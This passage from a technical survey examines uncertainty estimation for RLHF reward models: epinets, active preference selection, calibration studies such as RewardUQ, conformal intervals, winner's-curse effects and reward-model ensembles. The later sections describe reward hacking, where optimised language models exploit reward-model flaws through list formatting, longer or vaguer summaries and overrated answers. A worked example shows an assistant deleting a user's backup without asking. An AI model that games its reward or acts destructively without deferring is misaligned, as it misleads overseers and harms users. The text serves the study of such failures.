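averaged over z and summed over the examples, plus a penalty on the trained weights. Each cᵢ is a fixed random direction of length 1, so σcᵢ·z acts as extra label noise that differs for each z. This is the same device that made each fit in ensemble sampling an exact posterior draw. As the number of components in z grows, the distribution of f(·, z) converges to the exact posterior.

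The limit matters because the noise on different examples is independent only if their directions are at right angles, and random directions approach this only in high dimensions. With one weight and many examples, the epinet's variance would typically have a relative error of about √(2/D), where D is the number of components in z, or 50% for D = 8 and 26% for D = 30. A linear epinet's weights can also vary in at most D independent directions, so with 100 features and D = 8 it would express no uncertainty in at least 92 of the 100. A nonlinear epinet is less restricted, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

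The main experiments also left out the added noise. Osband and colleagues justify this for photographs by noting that people almost always give identical images the same label. When labels are noisier, they suggest randomly omitting some examples for each z. Leaving out the noise matters for reward models because annotators often disagree and, as the last section showed, fitting noisy labels without it can make an ensemble overconfident.

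### Tests of joint prediction

The Neural Testbed generates classification problems from random networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 examples, at three levels of label noise, and then predicts new labels. The error is the KL divergence from the predictions of someone who knows the true network. The first version used two-dimensional inputs and gave these results:

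| Method | Expected calibration error | Error on one label | Joint error on ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (z generates the weights) | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
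| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods differ little in the first two columns of numbers, and the ensemble with prior functions has the worst calibration error despite its good joint predictions. A designer who chose by calibration error would pick the single network, which represents no epistemic uncertainty. Langevin sampling did best but took orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

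In later tests with inputs of up to 100 dimensions, an epinet made better joint predictions than a deep ensemble of 100 networks, though it used less than twice as many parameters as one of those networks. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added epinets to trained image classifiers and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 networks. The epinets did not improve marginal predictions much, but their joint log-loss was far lower than that of the largest ensemble.

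The joint test on ImageNet is narrow. Labels of randomly chosen images are nearly independent, so ordinary batches would reveal little about joint predictions. This may help explain why Wang, Sun and Grosse, as quoted by Wen and colleagues, reached the opposing result that joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice. Osband and colleagues instead chose two images at a time and repeated them to make a batch of ten. Cropping and flipping the copies gave similar results. The test rewards a network for recognizing that copies of an image share a label, but provides little evidence about whether a mistake on one image implies a mistake on a different one. Image labels are also nearly free of noise, so a network could do well by treating all its uncertainty as epistemic. A reward model that did the same would be making a serious error when annotators really are split 60/40.

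On the Testbed, the epinet's joint predictions got worse when the scale of its prior part was very small or very large. On ImageNet, sharpening the outputs after training improved joint log-loss considerably, which suggests that the original spread was wrong.

### Tests of exploration

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether better joint predictions lead to better decisions. Its agents use Thompson sampling, drawing a new z for each round or episode. In the first task, a random network determined the reward probabilities of 1,000 actions, each described by 100 numbers. Agents had 50,000 rounds to find good actions, and the paper averaged results over 30 random seeds.

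The epinet had the lowest regret of the six methods tested and used far less computation than large ensembles. The quality of a method's joint predictions on the Testbed correlated with its performance in the bandit at 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81). For marginal predictions, the correlation was −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21).

The correlation of 0.73 is less general than it looks, because the data points are repeated runs of only six methods. Three of these (the epinet, the hypermodel and one kind of ensemble) have prior functions, which might account for much of the correlation.

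The second set of tasks was bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning problems designed to test abilities such as exploration and memory. The epinet performed about as well as large ensembles with prior functions, again with much less computation. Only these two methods consistently solved large versions of Deep Sea, the exploration task from earlier sections. Dropout and deep ensembles without prior functions performed much like a single network. The epinet was somewhat less robust than other methods to changes in reward scale, even though all agents with prior functions first took 100 random steps to set the scale of the prior.

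### A benchmark that resembles the learners

One objection to the Testbed is that its random networks resemble the networks being tested. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the two architectures match, and suggest this as one reason ensembles improve calibration on other datasets but not on the Testbed. The problem is worse for the bandit. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* describes the epinet's prior part as a mixture of networks drawn from the same distribution as the true reward function. A designer who could sample from the corresponding distribution for human preferences would already have a correct prior.

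In reply, Osband and colleagues kept the tuned methods fixed and changed the data-generating networks, using seven activation functions and widths from 5 to 100. Methods that did well at joint prediction or in the bandit under one generator also did well under the others. Marginal scores were much less stable, and the order of the methods sometimes reversed. But all these generators were small random networks. The ImageNet results avoid this limitation but test only predictions. The bsuite results are the strongest reply because they involve decisions in tasks that no neural network generated. They show that prior functions help an agent explore simple environments, but not that the resulting probabilities are accurate enough for an off switch.

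### Choosing which answers to compare

With language models, the agent experiments by asking a person to compare answers. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used an epistemic neural network as the reward model and tested several ways of choosing the answers to compare. Double Thompson sampling, which selects each answer with the probability that it is the best, worked best. It reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than passive data collection. The language model stayed fixed while the reward model was trained.

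In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both models as comparisons arrived. They used a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Instead of an epinet, the reward model has 100 small output heads on a shared network, each with its own fixed prior network, and z is the head's number. These additions increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The algorithm calculates the variance across the heads' predictions of which answer in each pair would win, and requests a comparison for the pair with the highest variance. This variance is the epistemic term from the start of the section. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The predictions of the untrained reward model's heads varied most for "positive" against "Neutral", and least for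 "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold gains. They expect a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons, but that estimate relies on fitting a curve to each method's results and extending the offline curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they used.

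Modeling uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The new method also updates the language model continuously and adds a small positive constant to each training signal to prevent a collapse in performance. Asghari and colleagues found that these changes beat offline training even without a model of uncertainty, and that choosing informative pairs improved the results further.

A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, supplied the comparisons instead of people. It scored the answers and sampled a winner with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the learner's assumption about how choices arise was exactly right, which it would not be for real annotators. The same reward model judged the final language models, so an answer that exploited its flaws would have counted as an improvement.

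Choosing comparisons is an easier task for an approximate posterior than deciding when to defer, because the algorithm only needs to rank pairs by variance. If every variance were four times too small, it would request the same comparisons. A bad ranking wastes labels but causes no immediate harm. A mistake that all 100 heads share is more serious, because the heads then agree and the algorithm doesn't request a comparison. The heads also learn from the same noisy choices without added noise, so they may stop disagreeing too early.

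The same DeepMind team developed the Testbed, the epinet and the 2026 language-model method. The team's code for the 2023 experiments is public, and the experiments cost less than $10 to run in the cloud. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

Other researchers have begun to use the epinet for caution instead of exploration. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent on a fixed dataset and uses an epinet to generate sets of plausible values for its actions. Each draw of z gives values for all the actions together, so the set can represent correlations between their values. The accuracy of the prior part matters more here, because an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't correct a bad prior by trying the action.

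## Measured calibration of uncertain reward models

Researchers developed most of the methods in the last five sections using photographs, random networks and small simulated tasks. A reward model for a language model starts from a network pretrained on a large amount of text. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, but it can also make the members of an ensemble too similar for their disagreement to show where they are uncertain.

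### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles in which every member started from the same pretrained language model. They gave each member its own randomly initialized final layer and trained all of its weights on its own random half of the data, which consisted of human choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. At five minutes each, 100,000 such labels would take one person about four years.

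Gleave and Irving used the ensemble for active learning, aiming to reduce the expense of labeling comparisons. They repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and labeled the one rated most informative, up to 4,096 labels. They tried choosing by disagreement between ensemble members, by Thompson sampling, and by overall uncertainty. None of these methods did significantly better than choosing at random.

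To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate each ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities are roughly jointly normal after rescaling, the comparison with more disagreement in a random pair has the larger error about 58% of the time with 3 members and 62% with 42, compared with 50% by chance.

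The reward models' probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels only because it keeps each member close to that model, which also limits how much the members can differ. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later reported that sharing pretraining data does limit the diversity of reward models.

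The experiment covered one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. Active learning has worked elsewhere, including in Asghari and colleagues' method from the last section, which gave each head its own fixed prior network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports labelling efficiency and calibration in simulated control tasks at least as good as those of four other Bayesian methods. Its method trains a network briefly by gradient descent, finds the few directions in which the weights changed most, and keeps a Gaussian posterior over only those directions, which it updates after every answer.

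That choice of directions could be a problem for a cautious agent. In the earlier linear reward model, for example, training never changed the weight on code formatting, so that weight would lie outside the chosen directions and the model would assign it no uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik's method can also use random directions, which would leave some uncertainty about that weight.

### Four uncertain reward models

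*RewardUQ*, a February 2026 study from ETH Zurich, compares four methods under the same conditions. Each method assigns an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define the interval r ± βu. The researchers set the multiplier β by hand.

- The first method leaves the language model fixed and trains 20 small networks, called heads, on its final features. A penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads stay different.
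- The second trains eight low-rank adapters, each with its own linear output, so the features can differ between members too.
- The third has no separate reward model. It trains the language model itself on the comparisons and scores an answer by how much more probable that answer has become. Twenty random dropout masks before the last layer give 20 scores.
- The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, which scores an answer as θ·z, where z is the list of the language model's features for that answer and θ has a Gaussian prior.

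In the first three, r is the mean of the scores and u their standard deviation. The Bayesian head uses a Laplace approximation, which gives

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ is the strength of the prior. The weight w is the slope of the sigmoid at the predicted gap between the two scores. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in replacing every w with 1, because updating H with new comparisons then takes little computation.

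For example, suppose the answers in 100 comparisons differ by one unit of detail and never in code formatting. With λ = 0.01, the entries of H are 100.01 for detail and 0.01 for code. The uncertainty is therefore 0.1 for one unit of detail and 10 for one unit of code. A pessimistic agent needs this contrast between tested and untested features, but the 10 is just the standard deviation of the prior, 1/√λ. The study chose λ from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to standard deviations of 32, 10 and 3.2, by testing on comparisons like those used for training. As with the ensemble's initial weights, such comparisons can't be used to determine which value is right for code.

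Setting w to 1 also makes the head overconfident about detail. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so the correct entry of H would be at most 25.01 and the uncertainty at least 0.2. The study then used β = 0.5 for this head, compared with 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. The resulting interval of ±0.05 for a unit of detail contains at most about 20% of the Laplace posterior.

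### Scoring the bounds

The score intervals for two answers imply bounds on the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The upper bound is the sigmoid of the first answer's highest plausible score minus the second's lowest, and the lower bound is the sigmoid of the first's lowest minus the second's highest. To test these bounds, *RewardUQ* sorts the comparisons into bins by upper bound and measures how far the observed frequency of preferring the first answer exceeds the average upper bound in each bin. The weighted average of these excesses is the expected bound calibration error. Because each comparison counts in both orders, the lower bounds give the same figure.

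A hypothetical model always gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.80 and is right 70% of the time. Its ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, whatever interval it reports.

| Reported interval | Bound error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bound error rises only when an interval excludes the observed frequency, so the useless interval from 0 to 1 has a bound error of zero. The first row gives a baseline for published figures. Without an interval, the bound error is half the ECE, because only one of the two orders can violate a given bound. A model with an ECE of 0.02 and no interval would therefore have a bound error of 0.01.

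The ranking score in the last column counteracts the reward for wide intervals. It calls a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. If T predictions are right and F wrong, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the version used for the main results is

C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T)

This formula penalizes confident mistakes too lightly for a deferring agent. Consider two models that are each right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons. One is confident every time, while the other is confident on only 400 comparisons and gets 20 of those wrong. Both score 0.397, but an agent that acted on every confident prediction would make 200 mistakes with the first model and 20 with the second. At this accuracy, a model raises its score by becoming confident about any group of comparisons that it gets right more than 70% of the time, but the robot in the off-switch example should keep asking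 until its probability exceeds 94.7%.

### Results on RewardBench

The researchers built the reward models on Qwen 3, a family of open language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also used Skywork reward models, Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required. The three training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, and two others with 77,000 and 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

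No method was best in every setting. The starting model and its size mattered most. The ensemble of heads and the Bayesian linear head, which can't change the features they receive, gained a lot from starting with a Skywork model. With an ordinary Qwen 3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback.

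Ranking scores improved by less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models' greater overconfidence. Its appendix shows that confident mistakes fell more slowly with size than confident correct predictions rose. A developer who moves to a larger model may therefore get a more accurate reward model without a matching improvement in its uncertainty estimates.

The calibration errors look low at first sight. For Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, ECE stayed below 0.1 and the bound error below 0.01. Across all the configurations in the appendix, ECE was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The main exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, whose bound error rose sharply. The study suggests overfitting as the cause.

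Whether a bound error of 0.01 is impressive depends on the ECE. If the ECE is 0.09, a model without intervals would have a bound error of 0.045, so the intervals have covered most of the miscalibration. If the ECE is 0.02, the bound error would be 0.01 even without intervals, so they may have contributed nothing. The smaller models also put most of their predictions near 0.5, where a low ECE is easy to achieve.

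Hyperparameter selection also explains part of the result. The researchers looked for hyperparameters with an ECE of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01 on UltraFeedback validation data, then picked those with the highest ranking score. They didn't tune on RewardBench, so the low errors there are still evidence that calibration can carry over to new questions. But nobody wrote the RewardBench answers to exploit these reward models. The researchers also did not train a policy on the rewards, because they wanted to assess the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning.

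Some miscalibration may come from the labels. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the usual training data record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice. It recommends keeping the annotator's confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities. AI annotators can state their confidence in every comparison, but this helps only if that confidence is calibrated, and language models are often overconfident.

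### Rewards without a zero

As described in the first section, adding 100 to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. In the dropout method, the reward formula contains a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing this term would require a sum over all possible answers, but it cancels when the method compares two answers.

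Three heads might score a pair of answers (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). All three score the first answer 1 higher, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. But each answer's score has a standard deviation of 1 across the heads, so with β = 2 the bounds on that 73% are 5% and 99%. The centring penalty in *RewardUQ* is proportional to the squared sum of the two scores, so it pushes every head towards (0.5, −0.5). If all three heads reach those scores, both bounds equal 73%, as they should when the heads agree.

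The loss for the Bayesian linear head has no such penalty. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels from every difference z⁺ − z⁻, so training never reduces its prior uncertainty. That uncertainty widens every interval, even though the feature has no effect on which answer is better. This may be why the head's intervals needed a smaller β. A designer could avoid the problem by calculating the uncertainty of the difference in reward between two answers, √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)).

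Centring is the right fix for ranking answers, but it removes uncertainty that a deferring agent needs. This follows from the Bradley-Terry model, although *RewardUQ* does not discuss it. The robot in the off-switch game has to know U, the value of its action compared with doing nothing, and comparisons between actions don't reveal it.

For instance, an assistant asked to free up disk space might consider deleting a backup, worth −1 to the user, or deleting the only copy of her records, worth −3. Annotators would prefer the first plan 88% of the time, as they would if the plans were worth 3 and 1. Centred scores are +1 and −1 in both cases. An assistant that treated +1 as U would delete the backup without asking, although doing nothing would be better. Further comparisons between the two plans would only make it more confident in the +1. An exact Bayesian with the same data would still be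 unsure whether either plan was worth carrying out, so it would have a reason to ask.

The simplest remedy is to include "do nothing" among the answers that annotators compare. They would choose the first plan over doing nothing 27% of the time if it is worth −1, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3. Annotators would have to make such comparisons for every kind of request, because the missing constant can change with the prompt. They would also have to judge what happens if the assistant does nothing, which can be harder than comparing two visible answers.

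### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Ratings on a numerical scale avoid the arbitrary constant, although a helpfulness rating of 3 still doesn't say whether the answer is better than none. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train reward models on ratings and give each score an interval by conformal prediction, a method that doesn't assume any particular shape for the errors. It works as follows:

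1. A network learns to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating, which divide the scale into bands of equal probability.
2. For each answer in a held-out calibration set, the method counts how many neighbouring bands it needs to reach the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of a given number of bands.
3. It finds the number of bands that is enough for about 90% of the calibration answers.
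4. The interval for a new answer is the narrowest block with that number of bands.

The guarantee requires the new answer and the calibration answers to be exchangeable (their order carries no information). The new answer's count is then equally likely to have any rank among all the counts. With 99 calibration answers, the method uses the 90th smallest count, and the new answer's count has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding it. This holds even if the network predicts poorly, though the intervals will then be wide.

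The 90% coverage is an average over answers, so it could come from intervals that always contain the rating for the easiest 80% of answers and contain it half the time for the rest. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals eventually achieve the stated coverage for almost every individual answer, but the proof requires that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and that the ratings for each answer have a single peak. The second condition fails when raters either love or hate an answer.

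They compared methods by the mean squared error on the half of the test answers that each method was most certain about:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
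| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Split conformal prediction does only slightly better than picking answers at random, even though it has the same kind of guarantee. In its basic form it gives every answer an interval of the same width, so the widths don't help an agent decide which scores to trust. Pan and colleagues' method does best on all three datasets. But the methods also predict different scores, so a lower error may come from better scores as well as from better uncertainty estimates. The comparison doesn't measure how often the intervals contain the true rating.

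Pan and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign that the score is unreliable. But the interval has to contain an annotator's rating, so it also widens when annotators disagree, and more data would not remove that extra width. On an unfamiliar answer, the network has to extrapolate the quantiles, and nothing forces them to spread out. The width therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and it may understate epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar answers, where it is largest.

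### When the answers change

Exchangeability fails once a developer trains a language model against the reward model, because the new answers no longer resemble the calibration set. If 10% of the calibration answers contain code, and the reward model is off by 2 points on these and by 0.5 on all others, an interval of ±0.5 covers 90% of answers. If training raises the share of code to 50%, the same interval covers only half. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make their intervals unreliable.

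A developer can correct for the shift by giving more weight to calibration answers that resemble the current ones. In the example, each code answer would count nine times as much as each of the others, and the interval would widen to ±2. The correction requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of answer has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited conformal methods in practice.

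*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) makes the estimate manageable by reducing each answer to a few features. A classifier learns to distinguish current answers from the original ones by these features, and its output supplies the weights. The paper checks coverage in a toy task where a small language model picks one of ten words, with true rewards from 0.1 to 1.0. With a target of 90%, average coverage was between 92.6% and 94.4% under eight training rules. The intervals were 0.36 to 0.43 wide on average, or about four steps on the ten-step scale. These figures average over all of training, so they could hide a decline in coverage towards the end. The trained models also picked the best word in only 20% to 39% of test cases, so they had not been strongly optimised against the reward estimates.

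The correction assumes that answers with the same features have the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. In the toy task, each word's reward depends on a fixed ranking rule that the model can't influence. A language model that writes its own answers might learn to produce the features of a good answer, such as a confident tone and a tidy layout, without the quality that used to accompany them. The weights would then be correct for the features, but the intervals would still miss the true rewards.

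## Penalising reward uncertainty during optimisation

A language model trained against a reward model learns to write the answers that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so optimisation favours overrated answers as well as good ones. Uncertainty estimates that are calibrated on a test set can therefore be badly wrong for the answers an optimiser picks. The usual remedy is to train several reward models and lower the score of any answer they disagree on.

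### The best of a thousand

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It measures each option once, with an error drawn from the same distribution, and picks the option with the highest score. For a randomly chosen option, the interval score ± 1.96 contains the true value 95% of the time, so these intervals would pass a calibration test. But the highest score averages about 4.6, while that option's true value averages about 2.3, and the interval around the highest score contains the true value only about a third of the time.

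An exact Bayesian doesn't have this problem. Given a score y, its posterior for the option's true value has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. The 95% interval, y/2 ± 1.39, is as reliable for the highest-scoring option as for any other. The posterior already conditions on the score, and learning that this score was the highest of a thousand adds no information about the option's true value.

This protection depends on the prior. If the agent wrongly believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2, it multiplies scores by 0.8 and expects the winner to be worth 3.7. Its 95% intervals then contain the true value for 97% of all options but only 70% of winners, so a test on random options would make the agent look slightly too cautious. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive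 to the prior after selection.

An agent can sometimes learn the prior from the scores themselves. *SAGE* (2026), which corrects the reported gains from a series of prompt improvements, uses a result called Tweedie's formula:

E[true value | y] = y + s² × (slope of log f at y)

Here s² is the variance of the measurement error and f is the density of all the scores. In the example, f is normal with variance 2, so the slope is −y/2 and the formula gives y/2 without using the prior. But the formula requires s², which a developer can't work out from a reward model's scores alone. Scores with a variance of 2 could come from true values and errors that each have a variance of 1, or from true values with a variance of 0.2 and errors with a variance of 1.8.

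*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The winners' average measured advantage was 5.0 points from the true average, and shrinking the measured advantages, as the posterior does, brought it within 0.6 points. Yet over whole runs, an acceptance rule based on the posterior mean did no better than always keeping the top scorer. The rule's formula assumes new questions for each decision, but these runs reused the same ones, so the current instruction had already benefited from luck on them.

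### When more search makes things worse

In the thousand-option example, the winner is overrated but still good, and searching more options finds a better one. With a million options, the winner's score averages 6.9 and its true value averages 3.4. Overoptimisation is worse, because the true value falls as the score rises. This can happen when a few answers have very large errors.

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all answers exactly, and their quality has mean 0 and variance 1. One answer in a thousand exploits a flaw and gets a score of 10, although it is worth −3. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

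| n | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −0.7 |

A test set of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no answer that exploits the flaw.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

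- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

Suppose ten reward models score an answer, and eight give it 3 while two give it −1. The mean score is 2.2, the minimum is −1, and the variance is 2.56. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, gives 0.92. If all ten models give a second answer 1.5, the mean ranks the first answer higher, while the minimum and the variance-penalised mean rank the second higher.

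Taking the minimum resembles the idealised pessimistic agent's rule, except that it covers a few trained networks instead of every plausible hypothesis. It protects against an overrated answer if at least one network rates that answer correctly.

### One formula for all three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the three rules from a single formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. This KL penalty keeps the model from changing too much. (β is unrelated to the interval multiplier in the last section.)

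The derivation replaces an answer's single score with a probability distribution p over its reward r. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a more pessimistic distribution Q, but must pay β times the divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q, p)

To find it, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r)exp(−r/β)/C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out KL(Q, Q*) and rearranging gives, for any Q,

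E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q, p) = β·KL(Q, Q*) − β log C

The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the adversary stays close to p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + v/(2β²)), so the effective reward is μ − v/(2β), which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

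For the ten scores above, the exact formula and the Gaussian version give:

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 1, the Gaussian version gives too high a value because it doesn't account for the dissenting scores all being low. At β = 0.25, it gives a value below all ten scores.

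*A Unifying Lens* recommends setting λ to 1/(2β), where β is the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune λ, but this rule is of limited help. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the rule gives a λ of 50, but they set λ to 0.5. With λ = 50, the ten scores above would have a combined reward of −126, whereas the exact formula would give −0.98, almost the same as the minimum. *A Unifying Lens* also allows the adversary's β to differ from the KL penalty, but developers would then have to choose λ themselves.

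All these rules also need enough reward models. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%. If only a fifth of plausible reward models would give the disputed answer a low score, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing none of them, in which case every rule returns 3.

### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators, following an earlier design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were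 trained on the same data, but differed in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, or about 75% when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, while optimising the minimum or penalising variance did not. The practical gain was smaller than the 75% suggests, because the ensembles' answers beat those of single models on only about 58% of prompts. With the 1.3-billion-parameter models, ensembles using the mean and the variance penalty won on 72% and 74% of prompts, respectively.

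Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. When the labels were noisy, training on the mean reward increased the variance between ensemble members about 2.5 times, so the language model was moving towards answers on which they disagreed. With the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%.

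The sample answers suggest a limit to these gains. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the model trained on a single reward model repeated many times that the airport was "a major hub". The model trained with the variance penalty wrote a tidier answer, but placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. The small reward models probably all lacked this information, so there was no reason for the error to make their scores differ.

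*Helping or Herding?*, a Google study from later that year, used real human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The following table shows how often the answer selected by an ensemble of five 3-billion-parameter models beat one from the original model, according to a larger reward model.

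| How the answer was selected | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Ensembles helped, especially those whose members differed in pretraining, but overoptimisation persisted in reinforcement learning. For assistant replies with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the judged reward from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model. With ensembles that averaged their members' rewards, the judged reward fell from 1.50 to 0.04 when the members differed in fine-tuning and from 1.75 to 1.22 when they differed in pretraining.

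Part of the difference in tone between the two studies comes from their labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes followed no pattern that every reward model could learn. People's mistakes often follow such a pattern, for example a preference for longer answers. In the synthetic design, the gold model also defines what counts as good, so an answer that scores well because of a quirk in that model counts as an improvement. The Google researchers used a second judge, a language model that had not seen the preference data, and it detected more overoptimisation than the judge trained on that data.

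They also found five specific tricks that the optimised models had learned and that ensembles did not prevent. The share of assistant replies formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes.

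### Why pretraining matters

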